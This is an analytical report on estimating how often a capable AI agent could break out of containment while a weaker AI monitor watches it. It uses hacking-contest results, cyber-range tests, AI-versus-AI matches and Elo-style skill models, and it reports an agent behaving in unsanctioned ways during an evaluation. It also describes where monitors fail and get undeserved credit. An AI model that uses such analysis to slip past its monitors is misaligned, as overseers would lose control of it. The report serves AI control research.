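# Attacker and Defender Skill in AI Containment: Estimating Breach Rates from Cybersecurity Competitions

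## What is being estimated and where the evidence comes from

AI containment means keeping an AI agent within the systems, data and actions its operator has allowed. An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can run commands, edit files and send requests over a network as well as answer questions. An agent can do more in an hour than a person can read in a day, so a common remedy is to have a second AI system review what the agent does. The second system has to run the whole time, which is a reason to pick a smaller, cheaper model, but such models are usually less capable.

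Suppose a strong agent writes and runs code on an organisation's internal network all year while a weaker model monitors it. The security staff want to know how likely the agent would be to get past its limits at least once that year if it tried. How likely it is to try is a separate question, which depends on its training and aims and has little to do with its hacking skill. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on a real incident in which an agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during a routine cyber evaluation. In October, AISI described the security changes it had made to its test environment and the work still to do.

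A *monitor* is a person or program that watches an agent's actions and can raise an alarm or stop it. A *breach* is an event in which the attacker gets something the defender was there to deny it. Anyone giving an estimate has to specify what that something is, because reading one forbidden file and taking over a whole network are both breaches but have very different probabilities. An *attempt* is one try at a breach, with a stated limit on time, money or computation. The definition includes the limit because success does not rise in proportion to effort. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered Claude in a contest between technology firms in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and two more in the following two days. The success rate per attempt would therefore be similar for a one-hour attempt and a two-day one, but the rate per hour would be much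 lower for the two-day attempt.

### Why hacking contests

Nobody has a long record of observed escape attempts by AI agents. Ordinary computer break-ins are a poor substitute because victims publish little about them and most failed attempts leave no public trace, so the success rate can't be calculated. Laboratory measurement is also unsettled. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation for US policymakers, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating the cybersecurity capabilities of AI systems.

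Hacking contests are among the few settings where skilled opponents meet repeatedly and the results are recorded. CTFtime, a website that tracks them, lists 140 teams for a nine-hour event in September 2025, with their scores and rating points. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) had 879 public events to work from in *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests during 2025 and gives these reasons for doing so: the human entrants, from high-school teams to professionals, provide a basis for comparison; the challenges are new, so the answers cannot be in the model's training data; and some contests have live opponents who adapt.

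The analogy between contests and containment is weak in two ways. A contest team usually starts outside the system it attacks, whereas a contained agent starts inside, with accounts and permissions from its operator. Contest organisers also plant flaws for people to find, while an organisation containing an AI agent tries to leave none. The first difference tends to make the estimated breach rate too low and the second tends to make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

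### Four kinds of evidence

A *puzzle competition*, which organisers usually call Jeopardy-style capture the flag, is a fixed list of security problems. Solving one yields a "flag", a string of text that the team submits for points. Teams only attack, and the only defences are those the puzzle's author built in beforehand. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found this to be the typical format. Organisers count flags and often record solve times. Many also set a puzzle's point value by how many teams solved it, so the solve rate also serves as the measure of difficulty.

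AI systems have done well enough at these puzzles to put the format's usefulness in doubt. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics about its own agent, calls them a solved game and cites 41 of 45 flags at the Neurogrid contest. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* gives a less one-sided account of the same contest, reporting that the team that finished all 36 challenges was human and that the best AI team finished 32. The contest took place in November 2025, several model generations ago. For estimating breach rates, the larger problem is that the scores have become hard to interpret as a measure of skill. In a yearly contest run by the training company Hack The Box, the median solve came 26 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after the start in 2026, but the challenges, the entrants and their tools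 all changed in between, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the difference is due to skill. *Skill or Shortcut?*, from Carnegie Mellon University's security institute, CyLab, reports scores bunching together to an unprecedented degree. Differences in skill are hard to measure when scores are so close.

In an *attack-defence competition*, each team protects its own live services while attacking those of its opponents. According to ENOWARS's *Playing a CTF*, a guide by the organisers of one such contest, every team receives a copy of the same virtual machine, running the same flawed services, and has about an hour to study it before the network opens. The organisers' server then places fresh flags on every machine every few minutes and checks that the services still work. Teams earn attack points for stealing flags, defence points for protecting their own, and further points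 for keeping their services available, so a team cannot defend itself by switching everything off. The scores therefore record how each team performs in both roles. According to Janse van Rensburg and Baker, a much stronger team can quickly take over servers and make them nearly impenetrable, and some weaker teams may go the entire contest without one successful attack. When two sides are equally limited, both can fail to capture anything. This kind of draw was the most common result in *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), which set AI teams against each other 23 times.

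A related format is closer to containment because it splits the roles. At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a *red team* of professionals attacks, while the *blue teams*, normally students, only defend and lose points whenever the red team gets into their machines and steals data. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 one of the eleven blue teams consisted of AI agents from Anthropic, working mostly on their own, and that it came seventh. The attackers also used AI agents, under close human direction, so even this result does not isolate one AI's skill against another's.

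A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt by hired specialists to break into a real organisation's systems. The defence is whatever the organisation has in place at the time, sometimes including security staff who do not know about the test. IEEE's overview *Penetration Testing* describes an engagement that begins with an agreed scope and written authorisation and ends with a report of findings, evidence and recommended repairs. The report lists weaknesses but does not count successful and failed attempts, so estimating a breach rate requires collecting many reports and calculating the share in which the testers reached a stated goal. This evidence comes from real systems that people depend on, but clients choose what the testers may touch, and organisations that pay for testing are not a random sample.

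A *cyber range* is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks and defence. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, lists students, educators and working professionals among the users, and AI laboratories and testers have since joined them. The attacker is whoever is being tested, now often an AI model, and the tester decides whether to include a defender. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests models on ranges including The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack is divided into 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes), and the testers count the steps completed. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, so the test resembles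 a contained agent's position more than a contest does.

Range results can go out of date quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title, with their cyber safeguards switched off, compromised it in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, so testing that model alone would have given a breach rate of zero.

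AISI notes that the ranges in its open-weight comparison have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Leaving out defenders can change the measured success rate considerably. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases on undefended networks, and in 0% to 55% once the experimenters added AI defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that useful assessments will probably need active defenders from now on. They add that such tests are far more complex and expensive to build, and that the outcome depends on how good the defenders are. A breach rate from a defended range is therefore specific to one pairing of attacker and defender, and applying it to another pairing requires some account of the skill gap in each.

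### Two sayings about attackers and defenders

Computer security experts have long disagreed about how much a defender's presence should matter. The better-known slogan, called the *defender's dilemma*, is that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats this as a long-standing structural advantage for attackers, and Anthropic calls it a truism. The National Academies consultation adds that AI might make the problem worse because software can speed up much of an attacker's work. Defenders are harder to speed up, since checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing repairs often require several teams to agree, and rushing these steps breaks things.

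The opposing claim is that an intruder must stay unnoticed at every step, while the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intrusion to start a response. Bejtlich (2009) named this the *intruder's dilemma* in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. The further the intrusion spreads, the more signs there are to find. Splunk (2022) makes the same case in a slide deck that lists the defender's dilemma under "lies", and Dragos argues that the attacker has to evade every layer of defence on the way to the goal. Both companies sell software for detecting intruders, so their support should carry somewhat less weight, though the argument does not depend on who makes it.

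The defender's dilemma assumes that failure does the attacker little harm. If the attacker can simply try again after each failure, and each new attempt has a fresh chance of success, a persistent attacker will eventually get in. The dilemma also assumes that the defender has lost everything once the attacker first gets in. Bejtlich grants much of this second point, since in most organisations one foothold quickly leads to others. A puzzle competition comes close to meeting both conditions, because nobody is watching and a wrong answer seldom eliminates a team.

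The intruder's dilemma holds only if the attack takes several steps, the steps leave traces, someone can see those traces, and the response arrives before the damage. Bejtlich says security teams often lack this visibility because other departments own the computers. An organisation running its own AI agent is better placed because it can record every command the agent issues, but it must still recognise which commands are hostile. Justin Grana, a researcher quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, observes that anomaly detectors rely on attackers standing out from normal activity, when it is hard to know what normal activity is. A new employee finding their way around a network can look just like an intruder. This difficulty is especially acute for a monitor weaker than the agent it watches, and if a monitor flags everything unusual, people will soon ignore its alerts.

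Securosis, a security research firm, suggests that which saying applies depends on the defender's goal. A defender who cares only about preventing the first entry faces the defender's dilemma. One who aims to detect and contain intruders can add barriers and monitors, and each addition leaves the attacker less room for error. This view has some merit. The defender's dilemma is about the number of attempts and the intruder's dilemma is about the number of steps within one attempt, so both can be true of the same network. Which one matters more over a year depends on how often an attempt succeeds, how often the defender catches one, and what happens to the attacker after being caught, all of which have to be measured.

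### The steps of the estimate

The estimate starts by defining what the agent would have to obtain for the event to count as a breach. A rating formula borrowed from chess then converts the skill gap between the agent and its defenders into a chance of winning. Comparing that chance with measured rates from competitions, penetration tests and cyber ranges shows whether it is close to what happens in practice. The result then needs adjusting for what an attempt costs, how many attempts fit into a year, how often the monitor catches an attack, and how often it raises a false alarm. The last step is to compare the figure with real incidents.

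## Deciding what counts as a breach and what counts as a defence

The same set of attacks can produce very different breach rates, depending on what the experimenters count as a breach and what they count as a defence. In *Cybersecurity AI* (October 2025), Francesco Balassone and colleagues used the 23 matches between AI teams mentioned earlier to examine whether AI is better at attacking or defending. Defence did better under one definition, but there was no clear winner under two others.

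### The 23 matches

The matches were 15-minute attack-defence competitions on a platform run by Hack The Box, each between two teams with identical flawed Linux machines. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With skill held equal, any gap between the attack and defence success rates should come from the tasks. But the defending agent started with full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's network address. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the study is useful for its method but not as a measure of what AI can do now.

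Each of the 23 matches had two teams, giving 46 results for each role. An attack counted as successful if the agent gained *initial access*, meaning it could log in or run commands on the opponent's machine. Balassone and colleagues compared the attack success rate with the defence success rate under three definitions of a successful defence, each stricter than the one before.

| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Rate | 95% interval | p-value against initial access |
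|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3–42.5% | – |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2–67.8% | 0.02 |
| Defender patches and keeps the service fully running | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9–37.9% | 0.81 |
| Defender does both and no intruder gets in | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6–28.2% | 0.21 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. Each is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two true rates were equal, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The defenders' lead in patching is significant by that standard. Under the two stricter definitions, the attackers are slightly ahead, but the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

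The data do not justify Balassone and colleagues' inference that AI agents find the two roles about equally hard. For the strictest definition, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 3.6 points in the defenders' favour to 29.7 points in the attackers' favour, so attackers could have a large advantage that the sample was too small to detect. Even the count of 46 team results overstates the sample, because two teams working on copies of one machine tend to perform similarly. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched something or neither did.

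A more basic problem is that a machine could be both patched and broken into, or neither. A patch counted if it fixed any flaw, including one the attacker would never have found. In the published match records, intruders got into 8 of the 25 patched machines and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones, so patching did not visibly reduce intrusions. Some patches may have come too late, and a machine with an obvious flaw is easier both to patch and to break into.

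For containment, a defence succeeds if it keeps the intruder out. By that standard, the defence held on 33 of the 46 machines (72%), or on 18 (39%) if the service also had to stay fully available. Depending on the definition used, the defence rate for the same 23 matches ranges from 15% to 72%.

The breach rate varies just as widely with the stage of intrusion counted as a breach. Attackers got into 13 machines (28%), captured the ordinary user's flag on six (13%) and captured the administrator's flag on one (2%). Hack The Box awarded attack points only for flags, so its scores miss some intrusions. Nine of the 12 draws ended with no flags captured and perfect availability on both sides, but in three of those nine, one team had got into the other's machine. In ten of the 11 matches with a winner, the teams had equal attack points, so availability decided the result. One team lost even though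 it was the only one to break into its opponent's machine.

Fifteen minutes is short for an attack with several stages, and Balassone and colleagues think the limit may have cut some attacks short. People also had to redirect the agents, which did not always follow the advice. Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025, so nobody can enlarge the sample.

The authors also have a commercial interest, since the agents on both sides ran on Alias Robotics' own framework, CAI, which the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt. A later version of *Cybersecurity AI* reports the same numbers but now claims to "decisively challenge" the idea that AI favours attackers. This is a reason to discount the interpretation more than the counts, which anyone can check against the match table.

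### How the rule and the time limit change the rate

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much the breach rate depends on the wording of the rule for counting breaches. In their 945 battles, one AI model tried to manipulate another into producing a forbidden output, such as a confidential password or the approval of unsafe code. Their main rule gives 108 breaches (11.4%). A broader rule, which looks for forbidden text in everything the defender wrote, gives 152 (16.1%), or 141 without the cases in which the defender may have approved code only after its flaw was gone.

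The choice of rule also changes which defender looks safer. Under the main rule, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less often than GPT-5.4 (7.9% against 9.5%, not a significant difference). Under the broader rule, they beat Claude Opus 4.6 more often (15.2% against 10.8%). In some of the additional breaches, the defender repeated text the attacker had supplied, which broke the rule but revealed nothing new. Those cases should count if the defender's job is to keep certain text out of its output, but not if its job is to keep a secret.

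The limit on effort made an even larger difference. When Jain and colleagues counted only the first round of each battle, the success rate against each of the three defenders was between 0% and 1%. With up to 15 rounds, it was between 7.9% and 16.8% and was still rising when the battles stopped.

### Defences that stop useful work

A defender can always prevent a breach by switching everything off. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker captured 20 of 30 flags on an undefended network of 30 machines, and none when AI defenders controlled every machine. The results table gives this as a defence rate of 100%, but the defenders had made every server unreachable, which would be a total outage in a working company.

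Attack-defence competitions award availability points to discourage this. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a contest called CyberArena that gives equal weight to stealing flags, holding flags and keeping the service working. But availability points can make a defence look better than it is. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a team earns 13 "defense points" for every round in which its service passes the checks, whether or not anyone attacked it. A team can therefore earn 104 points from eight rounds without being attacked, slightly more than the 100 it would earn for stealing a user's flag.

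It is clearer to report security and usefulness as separate numbers. Jain and colleagues did this in a competition they organised by also sending the defenders ordinary, harmless requests. The median team handled 96.6% of them properly at the first attempt. A defender that refused everything would have had a perfect security record but failed on these requests.

### Who gets the credit when an attack fails

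An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents a test platform on which an attacking program tries to extract planted, fictitious secrets from a language model while a defending program screens the exchange. One deliberately minimal defender blocked nothing in a run of thirty rounds but scored 100%, because the language model refused all thirty attacks unaided. A second run with a different language model gave the same result.

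For this reason Shen and colleagues record whether each round ended because the defence blocked the attack, the defence altered the reply, the language model refused on its own, or the attack succeeded. They then calculate an *attributed defence rate*, which counts only the rounds that the defence itself blocked or altered. The minimal defender's attributed rate was 0%. A working defence that blocked all six attacks it faced had 100% for both rates.

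A minimal defence shows its weakness only when the target model is less cautious. Against the weakest defender, attacks succeeded 0% of the time with one language model as the target and 70% of the time with another. Luck also matters, since three runs of one pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. A single run with no breaches is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and almost no evidence if the target would have refused anyway.

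The results table in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has a less obvious version of the same fault. It counts every flag the attacker failed to capture as a success for the defender. With no defender on the 30-machine network, the attacker took 20 flags and never reached the other ten. With a defender on one database server, the attacker again took 20, and the table gives that defender a success rate of 33% even though it had prevented nothing. Subtracting the 33% of flags that the attacker missed with no defender would have given the correct rate of zero.

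This matters a great deal for weak monitors. On a simulated military network in the same study, a small model called alias2-mini kept the attacker out of all 15 machines, matching the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, but this was mostly due to security measures already on the network. On a company network without those measures, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines with alias2-mini defending, as many as with no defender, and six with Opus 4.6 defending. These results come from single runs, but anyone who had seen only the military network would have concluded that the weaker model was good enough.

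### A checklist for containment

A containment test needs answers to five questions before the first attempt, because it is too easy to choose a flattering definition afterwards.

1. Which asset is the defender protecting? The answer should be narrow enough that two people reading the logs would agree on whether the agent obtained it. Other losses belong in a separate count. Shen and colleagues have a "partial" grade for rounds in which the attacker misses its stated objective but the target reveals something else confidential.
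2. Which stage of intrusion counts: finding a server, logging in to it, reading a file or copying the file elsewhere?
3. How much time, money and computation does one attempt include?
4. Does a defence that disables useful work count as a success? If it does, the report should give the amount of work lost next to the breach rate. Interruptions when no attack is under way are false alarms, which need their own measurement.
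5. Who gets the credit when an attack fails by itself? Answering this takes a second set of attempts with the monitor switched off.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software. The agent may use the code repository and a test machine, but it must not reach the payroll server. The security staff define the asset as the salary records on that server, and a breach as the agent reading at least one record. An attempt lasts eight hours and may use up to $50 of computation. A defence succeeds only if the agent's permitted work can continue, and the monitor gets credit only for attempts it stops.

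The staff then instruct the agent to try to reach the records, since an agent that never tries would make any monitor look perfect. With the monitor off, the agent reads a record in 60 of 100 attempts. With the monitor on, another 100 attempts end as follows (all numbers are invented).

| How the attempt ends | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent fails without the monitor doing anything | 40 |
| The monitor stops the agent before it logs in, and permitted work continues | 30 |
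| The monitor stops the agent before it logs in by shutting down all its work | 15 |
| The agent logs in, and the monitor stops it before it reads a record; permitted work continues | 9 |
| The agent reads a salary record | 6 |

The breach rate is 6%, but it would be 15% if the staff had counted logging in as the breach. A supplier of the monitor could truthfully advertise that 94% of attacks failed. Excluding the 15 shutdowns lowers that figure to 79%. Excluding the 40 attempts that failed unaided as well leaves 39 that the monitor stopped while permitted work continued, which is 65% of the 60 attempts that needed stopping.

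The rest of the estimate uses two of these quantities. The success rate per attempt, *s*, is the probability that an attempt ends in a breach before the monitor catches the agent, here 0.06. The catch rate per attempt, *c*, is the probability that the monitor detects and stops an attempt before a breach, here 0.54. Shutdowns count as catches regardless of how much work is lost. In the remaining 40% of attempts, the agent fails to cause a breach and the monitor doesn't stop it, so it can try again.

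## Converting a skill gap into a chance of winning

The 6% breach rate in the payroll example holds for one agent, one monitor and one network. If the company switches to a more capable agent, the staff can either repeat the whole test or estimate the new rate from the difference in skill. Chess players have had a formula for this kind of estimate since 1960, when the US Chess Federation adopted Arpad Elo's rating system.

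### The Elo formula

The formula follows from the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The model assigns each player a positive number called a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. An attacker of strength 3 facing a defender of strength 1 wins with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, which is odds of three to one.

An Elo rating puts strength on a logarithmic scale. As Neumann and Gros (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, the rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the original numbers, so an attacker rated A has odds of 10^((A − D)/400) against a defender rated D. Turning the odds into a probability gives:

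P(attacker wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − D)/400))

| Attacker's lead (points) | Odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The predicted chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change it. The gap is also meaningful only between players rated on the same kind of contest. An AI model that leads another by 200 points on a leaderboard for general conversation could have a much larger or smaller lead at hacking.

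Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest Functions*, a review of how economists model contests, gives another derivation, in which each side's performance is its skill plus some random luck and the better performance wins. If luck follows a bell curve, as Elo originally assumed, the results come close to the table above. If it follows a slightly lopsided curve called the extreme value distribution, the results match the formula exactly.

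### Role advantage

Two equally skilled chess players have roughly equal chances, but an attacker and a defender may not, because their tasks differ. Let R be the number of points by which the defender's role is easier. The formula becomes:

P(breach) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − D − R)/400))

Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time against equally skilled defenders. Their odds are one to nine, so R is 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points. An attacker with a 200-point lead in skill is still 182 points behind overall and succeeds about 26% of the time. With a 400-point lead, the attacker is 18 points ahead overall and succeeds about 53% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also lets skill differ by role, giving each AI model one rating as a guard and another as the system under guard.

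The same arithmetic recovers a gap from a measured success rate p:

gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

The 23 matches between equally skilled AI teams are a real example of a gap that comes entirely from role advantage. The last two columns of the table are predictions, because no stronger attacker took part.

| What counts as a breach | Measured rate | Defender's role advantage | Rate with a 200-point lead | Rate with a 400-point lead |
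|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 28% | 162 points | 55% | 80% |
| Capturing the user's flag | 13% | 330 points | 32% | 60% |
| Capturing the administrator's flag | 2% | 661 points | 7% | 18% |

Role advantage therefore depends on how a breach is defined as much as on the network. It is also hard to measure precisely. The 95% interval for initial access corresponds to a role advantage of 53 to 272 points, and the estimate in the bottom row is based on a single captured flag.

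Perfect records are harder to convert, because a success rate of 0% or 100% gives an infinite gap. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%, so they show only that the attacker is at least 183 points short overall.

### What to do with draws

Chess counts a draw as half a win. A score of 75% could therefore mean 75% wins and no draws, or 50% wins and 50% draws. The nearest thing to a draw in containment is an attempt that ends with neither a breach nor a catch. In the payroll example, 6 of 100 attempts ended in a breach, 54 in a catch and 40 in neither. The choice of what to do with those 40 changes the gap a great deal:

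- Counting each as half a win gives the agent a score of 26% and puts it 182 points behind.
- Leaving them out gives it 6 wins in 60, or 10%, and puts it 382 points behind.
- Counting them as wins for the defence gives it 6% and puts it 478 points behind.

Only the last of these converts back into the breach rate that the staff measured, so it is the right choice for estimating *s*. Anyone who converts a skill gap from a chess-style league table and treats the result as a breach rate will overstate the danger whenever draws are common.

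Jia and colleagues also describe a formula that keeps draws separate by adding a constant to the sum of the two strengths. In the payroll example, the agent's strength would be 6, the monitor's 54 and the constant 40. Tripling the agent's strength raises the breach rate to 18/(18 + 54 + 40), or 16%, the same as under the simpler method of counting draws as wins for the defence. Tripling the monitor's strength lowers the breach rate to 2.9%, compared with 2.1% under the simpler method. The simpler method underestimates the breach rate here because it also triples the resistance that comes from the network, which a better monitor doesn't change.

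### Resources instead of ratings

Ratings require a record of matches, whereas economists usually start from what each side spends. They call the formula that turns spending into a chance of winning a *contest success function*. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two families of these functions. In the older family, from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying, the odds equal the ratio of the two sides' resources raised to a power *m*, which determines how decisive an advantage in resources is. In the other, the odds depend on the difference in resources, just as Elo odds depend on the difference in ratings.

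The ratio and difference forms can give very different chances of winning. In the ratio form with *m* set to 1, an attacker with 20 units of resources against a defender's 10 wins 67% of the time, but one with 110 against 100 wins only 52%. In the difference form, with a steepness of 0.04 per unit taken from one of Hirshleifer's examples, both attackers win 60% of the time because both are ten units ahead.

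Taking logarithms turns one form into the other, as Jia and colleagues point out. Ratings fit the difference form, and budgets fit the ratio form if each doubling of the budget adds the same number of rating points. Neumann and Gros tested this condition for computing power by training 1,326 AI agents to play Connect Four and 714 to play the board game Pentago, then having the agents for each game play each other. For the best agents at each level of training computation, every doubling added about 66 points in both games, enough to win about 59% of games against an agent with half the computation. In an earlier study of the game Hex, Jones found a win rate of roughly two-thirds for the agent with twice the computation, which corresponds to 120 points. If the value of a doubling varies this much between board games, there is little basis for applying either figure to hacking.

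Hirshleifer preferred the ratio form for an open battlefield where both sides have full information, and the difference form where there are refuges, information is poor and the winner may be distracted. A side that spends nothing loses everything to any opponent who makes an effort under the ratio form, but keeps some chance under the difference form. Containment needs a property of each, because an agent that makes no effort gets nothing, but a company that spends nothing on monitoring does not lose every time. With the monitor off, 40 of the 100 payroll attempts failed, whereas a ratio of the agent's budget to the monitor's would have given a breach rate of 100%.

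### Estimates from expert judgement

Some organisations have neither match records nor comparable budgets. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method companies use to express security risk in money terms, relies on expert judgement. Experts estimate the attackers' *threat capability* and the defence's *resistance strength* as ranges on the same scale from 0 to 100. The chance of a successful attack is the chance that a random draw from the capability range exceeds a random draw from the resistance range. If capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 90, and resistance anywhere from 70 to 100, the attack succeeds 22% of the time.

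This is skill plus luck again, with the experts' ranges taking the place of luck. Because these ranges have fixed limits, raising resistance to between 90 and 100 makes the chance of success exactly zero, which the Elo formula never does. An expert who sets a range too narrowly can therefore give a rare breach no chance of happening. The scale also ranks attackers against each other, so 90 means more capable than 90% of them. That is reasonable for a bank worried about ordinary criminals, but an agent more capable than every human attacker would score 100 however far ahead it was. FAIR is most useful for a one-off estimate about human attackers when nobody has better data.

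### Skill as speed

None of these formulas accounts for time. Time-to-compromise models do, by treating skill as shortening the time to a breach, and some of the evidence for them comes from experiments with people. In the experiment described in *Security intrusion process* (1997), researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recorded what they did. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from such experiments to divide an attack into three phases. They expected most breaches to occur in the second, the "standard attack phase", and few in the first, while the attacker was learning, or in the third, when the attacker had to invent new methods.

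Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long it has been since the last one. If the average wait is T hours, the chance of at least one breach within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T). McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, took an average of about four hours for a team of two non-professionals from Jonsson's experiments. That gives a 22% chance for a one-hour attempt and 86% for an eight-hour one. These figures can't be, applied to a modern AI agent, because the students' speed doesn't indicate how fast an agent would be, and the constant rate holds only in the standard phase.

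Intrusions outside the laboratory fit the exponential curve less well. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution, which allows for more very long waits, fitted the times between intrusions significantly better. Successive intrusions on the same computer also tended to come closer together. The data cover many more systems than the student experiments but include only detected intrusions.

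McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory included attacker skill in a model of this kind. They estimated how many days attackers at four skill levels would need to compromise the most vulnerable component of an industrial control system. They did this for the original system, the system after a security upgrade, and a hypothetical version with no known flaws.

| Attacker | Original system | After the upgrade | No known flaws |
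|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

The upgrade removed 86% of the system's flaws but only 42% of those in this component, and it delayed the expert by less than a day. These figures come from a model, and nobody timed real attackers to check them. The skill levels depend partly on one expert's judgement of 20 flaws, and McQueen and colleagues say they chose eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily" as the average time for a well-prepared attacker. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) identifies several mathematical shortcomings in the model and replaces the four skill levels with a continuous scale.

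Even so, the table shows how a fixed rating gap can mislead. If waiting times are exponential and the limit is seven days, the novice has a 12% chance of winning against the original system and the expert has a 91% chance, a gap of about 750 Elo points. When the system has no known flaws, their chances are 4% and 28%, a gap of about 410 points. The attackers are the same in both cases, so no single pair of ratings fits both systems.

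*Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* adds a defender who may detect the attacker and interrupt the intrusion. The attack is then a race, and if the times to breach and to detection are both exponential, the attacker's chance of winning follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose an agent needs an average of 40 hours to cause a breach and a monitor needs an average of 10 hours to catch it. The monitor is four times as fast, so without a time limit the agent causes a breach in one attempt in five. With an eight-hour limit, 12.6% of attempts end in a breach, 50.6% in a catch and 36.8% in neither. A time model is the better choice when attempts vary in length or when an alarm takes a while to reach someone who can act on it.

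### Testing the assumptions

Elo ratings reduce all of a player's skill to one number. If that is right, ratings are *transitive*: if A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A should beat C 91% of the time. Real players can break this rule, as in rock-paper-scissors, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A.

A containment team can check the assumption with two agents and two monitors. Suppose the first agent gets past monitor X 10% of the time and monitor Y 30% of the time, and the second agent gets past monitor X 26% of the time. The formula predicts that the second agent gets past monitor Y about 58% of the time. If the team measures 20%, the second agent has a weakness that monitor Y catches, and one rating per player is not enough, so the estimate should use the measured rate for each pairing.

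Extrapolation is riskier still, because curves that nearly agree at ordinary rating gaps can differ enormously at large ones. At a gap of 400 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker side a 9.1% chance and Elo's original bell curve gives 7.9%, a difference that would take thousands of attempts to detect. At 800 points the chances are 1.0% and 0.2%, and at 1,200 points they are 0.1% and 0.001%. In chess, weaker players win more often than the bell curve predicts. Nobody knows which curve fits containment, so a very low breach rate calculated from a large rating gap depends mostly on the choice of curve.

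Additional skill can also make no difference, for example when an attacker already finds every flaw. The ratings that Neumann and Gros measured rose steadily with computation and then flattened as the agents approached perfect play. Engels and colleagues build such a plateau into their model at both ends of the skill range.

### When the curve is a step

A smooth curve makes sense when luck can decide the outcome. With a hard technical barrier, such as a network link that physically does not exist, luck may play no part. In that case the curve is a step, because attackers below some level of skill always fail and those above it always succeed. Both families of contest function allow for this. Hirshleifer notes that as *m* grows, the ratio form approaches Lanchester's equations of combat, a military model in which the larger force always wins. Jia and colleagues interpret the same limit as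 a contest with no noise.

McQueen and colleagues considered a version of the step for their control system, in which a determined attacker will get through any known flaw. Under that assumption, the upgrade did not protect the component they studied, because some of its flaws remained. They thought the assumption too pessimistic in general, because it ignores how attackers differ, but saw some merit in it for a highly skilled attacker set on one target. A strong agent inside one company's network is close to that case.

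Steps can be hard to see in average results. If an agent always gets out of 10 networks in a set of 100 and never gets out of the other 90, its average breach rate is 10%, although no single network has that rate. A slightly better agent gets out of a few more, and the averages trace a smooth curve that may look just like Elo's. For a company with one network, the 10% describes uncertainty about whether its network is one the agent can get out of.

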